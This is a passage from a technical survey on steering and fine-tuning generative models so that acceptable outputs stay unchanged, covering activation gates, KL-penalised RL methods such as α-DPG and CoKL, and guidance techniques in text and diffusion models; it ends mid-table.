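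Thresholds don't carry over from one model to another. Lee and colleagues found that useful thresholds for detecting harmful prompts lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr. The direction of the test can also reverse between layers, with harmful prompts scoring higher at one layer and lower at another.

A threshold can also fail within a single model when the inputs change. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3-32B's ordinary activations in 31 languages and compared them with a capping threshold set in English. The English average was above the threshold, but the averages for the other 30 languages were below it, so capping would raise them even though the model was behaving normally. Languages with less text on the web tended to be further below. A tax question in Swahili would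 therefore probably get a larger correction than the same question in Spanish.

Yoo and colleagues compared average activations and didn't measure how capping would change the replies. Some of the shift might help, since jailbreaks succeed more often in languages with little training data. They suggest setting a separate threshold for each language. The axis may also need recalculating, because the Swahili version has a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the English one.

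In English, the Assistant Axis is an imperfect guide to harm. Lu and colleagues found that characters such as an angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the Assistant, although the demon agrees to more harmful requests. Across many characters, distance from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful replies at only 0.39 to 0.52. Requests for a particular writing voice also lowered the projection onto the axis. Capping is therefore likely to interfere when a novelist asks for a rougher, more ironic narrator, and none of the four benchmarks tests creative writing.

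The developer of any gate must decide how to handle inputs that resemble nothing in the calibration data. CAST can refuse whatever looks harmful, but it may then miss new kinds of harmful request. It can also reverse the test and refuse whatever doesn't look like, say, a health question. Lee and colleagues found that reversed gates also worked on four kinds of request absent from training, including gambling and malware, and that they worked better when the permitted topic was very distinct from the others. The reversed rule suits a narrow medical assistant, but it would make a general assistant refuse every benign topic its developer forgot to include.

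### Targets that appear midway through a reply

CAST turns steering on or off based on the prompt, before the model writes a reply. If the same question gets both good and bad replies, CAST therefore steers all of them or none.

A prompt-level gate has more information to use in longer conversations. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, so a gate that rechecked the conversation at every turn could anticipate much of a model's drift. It would still miss the part that depends on how the reply develops as the model writes it.

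A token-level gate can stay off until it detects a problem. If it first fires at token 200, the first 199 tokens are exactly what the reference model would have written. But it can't remove a word the model has already generated, so to prevent an insult, it has to react to activations that precede the insult. This may sometimes be possible. In the banana experiment, DSAS steered particularly strongly at the prompt and at points where the model could have started writing about bananas.

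Steering before the text is finished relies on a prediction, which leads to the unnecessary interventions that Einbinder and colleagues describe. Lowering the threshold catches insults sooner but causes more of these interventions, while waiting for firmer evidence lets more insults through. Only checking the finished text avoids this tradeoff.

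## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

When a gate stays off, a steered model computes exactly what the reference model would. Reinforcement learning (RL) can't guarantee this, because it changes the model's weights, and the same weights produce every reply. With a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty, the model that maximizes the training objective keeps acceptable replies in their original proportions to one another. In practice, training often ends far from that model, and some acceptable replies become much rarer.

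### One training step

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt. One step works like this:

1. The current model writes a group of replies, often eight, to each prompt in a batch.
2. A grader gives each reply a reward. For the insult-free assistant, this could be 1 for a clean reply and 0 for an insulting one.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
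4. It adjusts the weights to make every token of a reply with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of a reply with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, such as 20%, within the step.

If six of the eight replies are clean, each clean reply gets an advantage of 0.58 and each insulting one gets −1.73.

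Clipping limits the change in a single step, but small steps can add up over hundreds of updates. The KL penalty limits the total. In one common version, the developer subtracts

β log[q(y)/p(y)]

from the reward of each reply y, where p is the frozen reference model and q is the current one. *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes the same penalty as a sum over tokens. A reply that has become 1.25 times as likely loses 0.223β of its reward. At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero and begins to matter only once the model has drifted. Some developers set β to zero and rely on clipping alone.

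### Prompts that already pass

If all eight replies that GRPO samples for a prompt are clean, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward term produces no update. This happens 92% of the time for a prompt that draws clean replies 99% of the time, compared with 17% for a prompt that draws them 80% of the time. The reward term therefore produces few updates on prompts that need no correction, which makes GRPO look like a gated method.

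However, other prompts in the batch still change the shared weights, which can make the model much worse at tasks those prompts don't cover. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters was trained on math, then on chat prompts alone, without a KL penalty. During the chat stage, its average math accuracy fell from 45.9% to 4.1%.

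A KL penalty can pull the model back toward the reference model on prompts whose replies are all acceptable, but only if the developer applies it to those prompts. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, note that a common technique called dynamic sampling builds each update only from prompts whose replies earned different rewards. If the penalty covers only those prompts, it skips the ones whose replies were all acceptable.

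### Why training misses the ideal

One cause is graded rewards, which shift probability among acceptable replies even at the optimum. GRPO can also magnify small differences in reward, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight replies are clean, and a grader gives four of them 0.60 and the other four 0.61. Their advantages are then −1 and +1, the same as if half the replies had been insulting. Shen and colleagues use a variant that skips the division, which would give −0.005 and +0.005.

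A pass/fail reward avoids this problem but has another. The model writes common replies more often, so training reinforces them more often. In an idealized model with a separate logit for each reply, exact gradients and no KL penalty, the log of the ratio between two acceptable replies y and y′ grows at a rate of

[1 − q(A)] × [q(y) − q(y′)],

where q(A) is the share of acceptable replies. The more common reply therefore pulls ahead until no failures remain. The table applies this to the assistant from the second section, stopping when 99% of its replies are acceptable.

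| Model | Full explanation | Short explanation | Question | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Original proportions, 99% acceptable | 62% | 25% | 12% | 1% |
| Idealized training, 99% acceptable | 84% | 11% | 4% | 1% |

Both lower rows would earn the same average reward, but a KL penalty favors the first. With exact gradients and enough steps, the penalty would restore the proportions. Real training, however, stops after a limited number of noisy steps.

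Small groups add to the problem, because a reply with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. If the model stops writing an acceptable reply, the reward can't bring it back, because training rewards only replies that the model writes.

The direction of the KL penalty determines whether it can restore a reply that the model has stopped producing. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the current model's replies, so a lost reply never appears in the estimate. The forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages over the reference model's replies, which still include the lost one.

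The direction of the KL penalty matters less at the optimum. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a change to the rewards that gives both penalties the same best model. The change preserves the ranking of rewards, so replies with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities under either penalty. Switching direction also doesn't stop a graded reward from shifting probability among acceptable replies. With the grader from the second section that favors short replies and β = 0.2, a reverse penalty reduces the probability of the full explanation from 50% to 22.1%, and a forward penalty reduces it to 21.7%. The forward penalty also leaves more insults, at 3.8% compared with 0.4% under the reverse penalty.

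### Collapse onto a few answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes trained models to give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers often attribute this collapse to poor exploration or the reverse KL. With a small β, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimal model concentrates on a few answers under either forward or reverse KL, so a better optimizer would only reach that model more reliably.

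When β is small, the highest-scoring answers displace the rest, as the second section showed. If β is 0.01 and one answer scores just 0.1 less than another, its probability relative to the other's falls by a factor of about 22,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be too small for anyone to see the answer.

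If two correct answers earn equal reward and the reference model gives one 100 times as often as the other, the optimum keeps that 100-to-1 ratio. This is success for a developer who wants to leave acceptable outputs alone, though a researcher who wants varied answers might call it collapse.

The proposed fixes therefore have a drawback for that developer, because they increase variety by changing the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the target distribution gives substantial probability to every group of high-scoring answers, and they report better and more diverse results for language models and for models that design chemicals. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional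 to their rewards. Equally good answers become equally likely, even if the reference model strongly preferred one of them.

### Aiming at the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the original proportions as the goal but change how training approaches it. Their target is p_A, the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. They argue that the reverse KL, not this target, reduces diversity. Ordinary RL implicitly minimizes the reverse KL to a version of the target, and when a model can't match the target exactly, the reverse KL penalizes dropping correct answers less than including wrong ones. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) similarly argues that researchers have focused on the reverse KL and neglected alternatives that might preserve diversity.

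Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of measures that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. It replaces the pass/fail reward of a reply y with

min{[p_A(y)/q(y)]^(1−α) − 1, 10}.

A wrong answer always scores −1, because p_A(y) is zero. A correct answer scores zero if its probability matches the target, above zero if it has become too rare, and below zero if it has become too common. At α = 0.25, a correct answer scores +0.68 if it is half as likely as it should be and −0.41 if it is twice as likely. With a low α, a group in which every answer is correct can therefore still produce updates that restore the original proportions. At α = 0.999, both scores are within 0.001 of zero, so the reward is little more than pass/fail.

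Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the distance from the target splits into two parts:

[1 − q(A)^α] / [α(1 − α)] + q(A)^α × D_α(q_A, p_A).

The first term depends only on the share of correct answers, and D_α measures how far the proportions among those answers have moved. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so the proportions have little effect. As α approaches 0, the sum becomes −log q(A) + KL(p_A‖q_A), where both terms matter.

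They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems, then had it attempt each of 200 new problems 256 times. Higher numbers in the last column of the table mean that the proofs drew on a wider variety of earlier results.

| Method | Success per attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Variety (entropy) |
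|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Training with GRPO without a penalty made the model much more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but the trained model solved 11 fewer problems than the reference model when both had 256 attempts. On one problem the researchers examined closely, it wrote the same proof 16 times in a row. The model trained with α-DPG at α = 0.25 solved four more problems than the reference model and also had a higher success rate on single attempts.

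An ordinary KL penalty came close, though. α-DPG at α = 0.25 led GRPO with a strong penalty by three problems out of 200 and by 1.3 points per attempt. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs was about level with α-DPG at α = 0.9. The main benefit of α-DPG may be that one setting, α, moves the model smoothly between accuracy and variety. The evidence comes from one task and one base model. Low values of α also need the cap of 10 in the formula to keep training stable.

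Preserving variety this way also leaves more outputs that fail the check. In theorem proving, Lean easily rejects a bad proof, but an insulting reply reaches the user unless another filter catches it. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to the check could be a greater concern when developers use such methods to align a model's behavior.

### Penalizing drift only among correct answers

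CoKL, short for Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization, keeps the usual reward and narrows the penalty. Its loss is KL(p_A‖q_A), which equals

−Σ p_A(y) log q(y) + log q(A)

plus a constant. The first term makes the reference model's correct answers more likely. The second cancels the incentive to raise their total probability, so that only their proportions count. In practice, training raises the likelihood of stored correct answers from the reference model and lowers that of correct answers from the current model. The two pushes cancel on average when the proportions match.

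With a pass/fail reward on the same prompts, the best model under this loss always answers correctly and keeps the original proportions among correct answers, for any value of β. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the best model still gives some wrong answers.

In a small simulation that tested this directly, each input had 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct, and the reference policy was trained to put about 10% of its probability on those 12. With every method at about 96% correctness, CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use, and kept them closer to their original proportions, than entropy, forward KL or reverse KL penalties did.

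The main experiment tested whether CoKL could protect math skills while a model learned to chat. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on math for 200 steps and used the results as reference models. They then trained the models on chat for 600 to 800 steps, with a reward model scoring the replies. The penalties applied only to a stored sample of up to 512 math prompts, and nothing limited changes to chat replies.

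The table scales scores separately for each model size. For math, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a KL penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before that training and 100 is the score after it. "Correct-only" methods apply the penalty only to correct answers but lack CoKL's correction for the total probability of those answers.

| Method | 0.6B: math | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: math | 1.7B: chat | 4B: math | 4B: chat |
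|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse KL | 68.4 | 85.2 | 26.4 | 101.8 | −340.1 | 78.3 |
| Forward KL | 70.9 | 92.6 | 72.9 | 98.1 | 45.3 | 101.7 |
| Correct-only reverse KL | 48.2 | 87.3 | 5.3 | 102.3 | 4.0 | 89.0 |
| Correct-only forward KL | 73.6 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 98.4 | 43.1 | 103.7 |
| CoKL | 72.4 | 100.5 | 75.1 | 101.5 | 45.8 | 104.0 |

CoKL's average scores across math and chat were 86.5, 88.3 and 74.9 on the three models, beating the best alternative by 2.4, 2.4 and 1.4 points. The paper gives no margins of error, so leads this small could partly be due to chance.

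The scale can also exaggerate differences. On one math benchmark, chat training without a penalty lowered the 4B model's accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points, so each further point lost lowers the score by about 18. This explains part of the −340, but average math accuracy did end much lower with the reverse KL penalty, at 23.6% compared with 56.0% without any penalty. The researchers had tuned the penalty's strength only on the 1.7B model.

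CoKL's math accuracy was still 9.5, 6.0 and 7.5 percentage points below the reference models'. On OlympiadBench, the hardest math test for the 4B model, CoKL barely reduced the loss. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 41.0% with CoKL and to 39.0% without a penalty.

CoKL and correct-only forward KL differed by at most 0.4 percentage points in average math accuracy, so most of CoKL's lead came from learning chat better. Experiments that removed or added parts of the method support this reading. Without the stored correct answers, the 1.7B model's math score fell from 75.1 to 3.9. Removing the other term turns CoKL into correct-only forward KL, which lowered the math score by 1.8 points and the chat score by 3.0. Adding a penalty for falling below the reference model's share of correct answers lowered the combined score on all three models and did not consistently improve math.

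It is less clear why CoKL protects accuracy. Chat training doesn't reward math, and the ideal CoKL loss would be zero even for a model that answered only 1% of math problems correctly, as long as its correct answers kept the same proportions relative to one another. Part of the protection probably comes from how the loss is estimated. When all eight of the current model's answers to a problem are wrong, the second term disappears and training just makes the stored correct answers more likely. All eight were wrong in 16% of groups for the smallest model and 3% for the largest. This extra push is strongest on problems the model has nearly forgotten. It has 43% of its full strength when the model answers correctly 10% of the time, but only 0.4% when the model answers correctly half the time.

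### Forgetting what training has taught

A model can also forget during RL on a fixed set of prompts. Shen and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting, because the model's own changes alter what it learns from. As the model improves, prompts drop out of the reward term when its answers to them are all correct or all wrong, and its replies to the remaining prompts change.

To measure this, the researchers track the success rate on each test prompt during training. The attained gain is the rise from the starting rate to the best rate so far, and the unrecovered loss is the drop from that best rate to the current one. The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on math using standard GRPO without a KL penalty, the average attained gain was 28.2 points and the average unrecovered loss was 17.5, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points.

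To separate the effect of this shifting curriculum from the rest of RL, the researchers saved successful answers from RL runs and used supervised learning to train one copy of each model on them in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, the loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. The gap remained when the researchers put back answers from groups in which every reply was correct, so the missing updates for those prompts can't be the only cause.

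Their remedy is to replay successful answers. The training system stores these answers as the model finds them, and each step includes some supervised training on them, with more weight on prompts the model rarely solves. On Qwen3-8B-Base, replay cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points. The attained gain was smaller, at 22.1, but final accuracy was higher, at 41.3% instead of 34.4%. With replay, the model solved 75.5% of problems within 64 attempts, close to the original 77.3%, compared with 68.8% under standard GRPO.

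A KL penalty towards the original model protected new successes less well than replay. On math, the penalty limited learning at two different strengths and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. On coding, the original models could already solve most problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited improvement. The penalty measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, so if the original solves a problem 1% of the time and training has raised that to 90%, the penalty pulls the success rate back down.

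Replay keeps some successful answers likely but isn't designed to preserve their original proportions, and Shen and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Another option is to periodically replace the reference model with a newer copy. This protects recent successes, but the penalty no longer limits how far the model moves from the original, so acceptable replies can drift a little further with each replacement.

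## Guidance during generation

Guidance adjusts the model's predictions during generation, so unlike training, it can steer one reply strongly and another not at all. In theory, it can produce the conditioned distribution exactly. Practical methods only approximate this, and many still steer outputs that were already acceptable.

### Weighting each token by its prospects

Let V(x) be the chance that the reference model, continuing from a partial reply x, will finish with an acceptable reply. Exact guidance multiplies the probability of each candidate token t by

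V(x followed by t) / V(x).

The new probabilities still sum to one, because V(x) is the average of V over the possible next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the new probabilities of its tokens. In that product, each intermediate V appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the V terms cancel except for V at the end divided by V at the start. V is p(A) at the start, and at the end it is 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for any other. An acceptable reply y therefore gets probability p(y)/p(A), as it does under the conditioned distribution.

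In the earlier example, the assistant is equally likely to start with "The" (always polite) or "You" (polite half the time), so V is 0.75 at the start, 1 after "The" and 0.5 after "You". The factors are therefore 4/3 for "The" and 2/3 for "You", which raises the probability of "The" from 1/2 to 2/3, as in the ideal model.

After "The", every factor is 1. This holds whenever V(x) is 1, because V(x) is an average of V over the possible next tokens, and none of those values can exceed 1, so all of them must equal 1. If a tax question never draws an insult, exact guidance therefore doesn't change the model's replies to it. When a prompt can draw either polite or insulting replies, exact guidance can still reword the polite ones, as the replay example showed.

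### Three ways to lose the off switch

Nobody can compute V exactly for a real model, so developers estimate it. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. FUDGE, for example, trains a classifier to predict whether a partial text will end up with the desired property.

Errors in the estimate distort the proportions of acceptable replies. Suppose the classifier puts V after "You" at 0.25 instead of 0.5, but is perfectly accurate on finished replies. The assistant now starts 80% of its replies with "The" and never insults anyone, but polite "You" replies make up only 20% instead of the ideal 33%. Later steps can't correct this, because the sampler rescales the probabilities at each step to sum to one. Errors also shift the odds between perfectly safe tokens. If the classifier rates one at 0.98 and another at 0.90, the odds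 shift by 9%.

Some developers use a quality score in place of a probability. Even a perfect forecast of the score then changes how likely acceptable replies are, because the same cancellation leaves each finished reply's original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to its score. For the assistant whose grader scores shorter replies higher, the full explanation scores 0.6 and the short one 1.0, so the full explanation goes from 2.5 times as likely as the short one to 1.5 times as likely.

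The last problem arises when developers raise the factor to a power to strengthen guidance, as they often do. With a power of 3 and perfect values, the assistant would start 89% of its replies with "The", and polite "You" replies would fall to 11%. Replies to a tax question would still not change, since 1 cubed is 1. But a higher power magnifies errors in the values, so the needless 9% shift becomes 29%.

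### A fixed boost for favored words

SWAI, proposed by An and colleagues, does not use a forecast. It compares texts that have a trait, such as easy reading, with texts that don't, and scores each token by how strongly it is associated with the trait. At each step, it takes the model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies the odds of a raised token relative to any token that wasn't raised by about 4.5.

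SWAI always steers, adding the same 1.5 whether or not the text so far is at the right reading level. It also always favors half the candidate tokens, even if few of them have anything to do with the trait. In the tests, 13% to 36% of the favored tokens had a score of zero because they weren't in the score table.

The share of tokens that such a boost must change depends on how much probability the favored half already has. At a temperature of 1, the boost raises a probability of 50% to 82%, so at least 32% of the tokens sampled at that step must change, no matter how sampling with and without the boost shares random numbers. If the favored half already has 95%, the minimum is about 4%, which would still change about 20 tokens in a 500-token reply. The highest this minimum can be, for any starting probability, is 36%.

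An and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether texts had the intended reading level. With Llama 3.1 8B, SWAI succeeded 84.5% of the time and a written instruction 37.1%, but the models tested were base models without instruction tuning, so the instruction is a weak baseline. Boosts of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 all did worse than 1.5, with 1.0 succeeding only 64.7% of the time. An and colleagues attribute the drop above 1.5 to the boost overriding the context and making the text less coherent. SWAI's perplexity was lower than prompting's in three of four comparisons, but when the target was politeness it rose from 18.6 to 25.9 on the larger model. None of these tests shows what the boost does to text that already had the right style.

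### Classifier-free guidance

Much of the research on withdrawing guidance comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps. At each step, it predicts the finished image from the noisy one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to make this prediction both with a prompt and without one, then exaggerate the difference:

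guided prediction = D(x) + w [D(x, prompt) − D(x)].

Here x is the noisy image and D(x) is the prediction without the prompt. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. (The w in Ho and Salimans is one less than the w here.) Developers usually set w above 1 because the images are sharper and match the prompt better.

In theory, guidance samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) × p(prompt|x)^w, where p(prompt|x) is the probability that image x belongs to that prompt. The previous examples also used a power like this, but here p(prompt|x) varies even among images that fit the prompt perfectly well.

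Suppose a single feature, brightness, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 across all images, and a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 across images of snowy fields. A brightness of 2 is the most typical for a snowy field, but guidance still pushes such an image brighter, because a brighter image is even less likely to show anything else. The extra push vanishes only at 2.67. With w = 4, the target distribution has a mean of 2.46, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.55. Guidance therefore makes the images too bright and too similar, although nothing was wrong with the originals.

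Real samplers don't reach even this target exactly, and the result can be worse. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) built a one-dimensional example with perfect predictions, so guidance could only do harm. At w = 6, the sampler almost never produced samples from one of the two clusters in the prompt's data.

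### Guidance at some noise levels only

Most of that damage happened at the start, when the image was nearly all noise. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance at this stage steers real models towards a few template images for each prompt, while guidance near the end makes little difference. They therefore use the chosen w only when the noise level lies between two limits, and w = 1 otherwise. In the toy example, switching guidance off at high noise restored the missing cluster.

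Tests of the rule on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, used FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). For the largest model, FID improved from 1.81 to 1.40 with guidance at only 6 of 32 steps. For two other models, it improved from 2.23 to 1.68 and from 3.04 to 2.40. The gain came mainly from better recall, a measure of diversity defined as the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, barely changed.

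Limiting guidance to an interval still applies the same schedule to every image, whether or not the image needs it. The best guidance weight was 2.0 inside the interval, compared with 1.2 when guidance ran throughout, so a snowy field that already looks right is guided more strongly than before, but for fewer steps.

### Guidance that depends on the fit

Feedback guidance varies the weight from image to image. Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, assume that the model's distribution for a prompt is contaminated, with a share π of what it should be and a share 1 − π of images unrelated to the prompt. Subtracting the contamination gives a weight of

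w = R / [R − (1 − π)],

where R is how many times more likely the prompt has become, given the noisy image, than it was beforehand. With π at 0.85, the weight is 1.02 when R is 10, 1.18 when R is 1, and 4 when R falls to 0.2. The push therefore shrinks as the fit improves but never quite reaches zero.

The model has to estimate R from its own predictions, and the estimate tends to be too high. Koulischer and colleagues correct for this with an offset that lowers the estimate at every step. Guidance would not switch on without this offset, so some of the guidance comes from the offset itself and would be applied even to an image that was already good.

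On a small ImageNet model with a random sampler, FID was 5.00 with a constant guidance weight, 3.76 with feedback and 3.59 with a fixed interval. Recall was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.75, and precision was nearly the same for all three. On these averages, adjusting guidance to each image had no clear advantage over using a well-chosen fixed interval. The feedback behaved as intended on text prompts, applying less guidance for "The Starry Night" than for a chameleon blending into graffiti, but Koulischer and colleagues didn't measure image quality for text prompts.

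### Pushing away from unwanted content

Negative prompts reverse the sign of guidance. The user names something to avoid, such as eggs, and the sampler moves away from the prediction for "eggs". *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024) points out that with a constant guidance scale, this push can be strongest when it isn't needed, because the predictions with and without "eggs" tend to differ most when the image looks nothing like an egg.

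Their fix follows from the same conditioning as V. If p is the chance that the noisy image will turn into one with eggs, then V = 1 − p. A diffusion sampler moves in small continuous steps, so instead of the ratio of two V's it needs the slope of log V, which is

−[p / (1 − p)] × (slope of log p).

The slope of log p is the direction towards eggs. The right strength is therefore p/(1 − p), which is 0.01 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 50% and 9 when p is 90%.

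On CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time. At high levels of removal, dynamic guidance kept the other classes better balanced and had a better FID than constant negative guidance for all four classes they show. They also asked Stable Diffusion for an English breakfast, first with "egg" as the negative prompt and then with an unrelated skyline. Constant guidance altered the picture both times, including a teacup unrelated to the skyline prompt. Dynamic guidance left the picture almost unchanged with the skyline prompt. This is the right kind of test for collateral change, but it covered five prompts, and they didn't use a classifier to check whether the eggs were gone.

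Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, object to the weight p/(1 − p) because it magnifies errors when p is high. An estimate of 99% gives a strength of 99, eleven times the strength at 90%, so developers have to cap it. Their alternative, CRG, scores how strongly the unwanted concept is present and leaves the prediction unchanged if the score is below a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, CRG makes the smallest correction that brings it back down, much as activation capping does. In practice, they multiply this correction by a number greater than one, so it is larger than the minimum needed.

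The table shows the FID between each method's images and the unguided model's images for ordinary captions when the method is set to remove nudity. Identical images would score 0.

| Model | Constant negative guidance | Dynamic negative guidance | CRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 44.8 | 50.3 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 35.8 | 34.1 | 35.5 |

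CRG's large lead on the oldest model disappears on the two newer ones. No score is close to 0, so if Choi and colleagues used the same random seeds for both sets of images, the threshold must still have allowed many corrections on harmless captions. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise at each step, CRG's score on the oldest model fell to 17.6, compared with 45.5 for constant guidance.

### Sparse repellency

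Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, use a gate with a simpler test. They draw a ball of radius r, called a shield, around each image that the model must not reproduce. At each step the model predicts the finished image. If the prediction x̂ is within r of a forbidden image z, they add

(r/‖x̂ − z‖ − 1)(x̂ − z),

which moves the prediction straight out to the edge of the ball. Otherwise they add nothing, and an image that never triggers a correction comes out identical to the one the original model would have made from the same seed.

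The method can also increase variety by placing shields around images the model has already made for the same prompt. When Kirchhof and colleagues asked for 14 pictures of a dog playing with a ball, the method changed 10 and left the other four unchanged. In this use, whether an image is acceptable depends on the earlier ones, because an otherwise acceptable image is ruled out if it is too similar to them.

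In a larger test, 40% of generation runs were being corrected a fifth of the way through, and 21% two-fifths of the way through, so at least 40% of the images were affected at some point. Most corrections were smaller than 5% of the model's own update, but early ones can still change an image a lot. Exact conditioning would need the probability that a run ends inside a shield, which is intractable, so the method bases its corrections on one predicted image instead. Early in the process this prediction is an average over many possible images, and some runs that trigger a correction would have ended up outside the shield anyway.

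The next table shows how using shields for variety affected six set-ups. Each cell gives the value without shields, then with them.

| Model | Recall | Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion, captions | 0.236 → 0.289 | 0.559 → 0.551 | 9.5 → 9.6 |
| Simple Diffusion, captions | 0.230 → 0.248 | 0.441 → 0.433 | 19.9 → 20.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, captions | 0.379 → 0.483 | 0.313 → 0.211 | 20.1 → 35.2 |
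| EDMv2, class labels | 0.589 → 0.600 | 0.518 → 0.508 | 3.4 → 3.5 |
| MDTv2, class labels | 0.623 → 0.634 | 0.401 → 0.407 | 4.9 → 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, class labels | 0.143 → 0.206 | 0.323 → 0.181 | 22.2 → 38.7 |

Diversity rose in all six cases, and the loss of quality was negligible in four. On Stable Diffusion 3, precision fell by a third or more, so a correction that is zero most of the time can evidently still do substantial damage.

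Kirchhof and colleagues also shielded all 1.2 million training images in ImageNet. The share of generated images that came too close to a shielded image fell from 7.6% to 0.16%, while the time per image rose from 2.4 to 13.5 seconds, mostly for searching the shields. Discarding bad images and starting again, which they dismiss as wasteful, would take an average of only 1.08 attempts per image at a 7.6% failure rate, with one search at the end of each attempt. Repellency makes more sense for prompts where nearly every attempt fails.

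### Acting only on uncertain words

Classifier-free guidance also works on text. The developer computes the logits with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. *Less is More* (2025) presents Minimal Test-Time Intervention, which does this only at positions where the next-token probabilities have high entropy (no single token dominates). At all other positions, it leaves the model's probabilities given the text so far unchanged. The paper reports better reasoning with almost no extra computation.

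*Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all the positions together. At each step, the method hides the words the model is least confident about and uses the result as the "without" version, which concentrates guidance on those words. The method beat standard classifier-free guidance by 3.9 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

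Uncertainty is a poor signal for when to steer if the goal is to leave acceptable outputs unchanged. A method that steers only when the model is uncertain would intervene on the first word of a story, where many words would be fine, but not on an insult the model is 99% confident in writing. Uncertainty is a reasonable signal in reasoning tasks, where an uncertain word may be the start of a mistake.

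### Timing in diffusion language models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) apply the idea of a limited interval to diffusion language models. They steer internal features rather than logits, but they also ask when to steer. To find out, they tracked when each trait takes shape during generation. In MDLM, a small model, sentiment was half settled after 23% of the steps and topic after only 2%. Steering the topic after that point mostly disturbs other things.

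Suppose a push at step t moves the trait by sₜ per unit of strength and adds KL divergence equal to ½cₜ times the strength squared. To reach a given total shift with the least KL divergence, the strength at each step should be proportional to sₜ/cₜ. The researchers cannot observe sₜ or cₜ, so they divide the steps into blocks and set the strength in each block in proportion to how much of the trait forms there.

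The comparison between this adaptive schedule and uniform steering uses the best strength for each. The table averages results from steering sentiment, topic or style alone. Control is a classifier's confidence that the text has the target trait. Fluency is a language model's rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Control: uniform | Control: adaptive | Fluency: unsteered | Fluency: uniform | Fluency: adaptive |
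|---|---|---|---|---|---|
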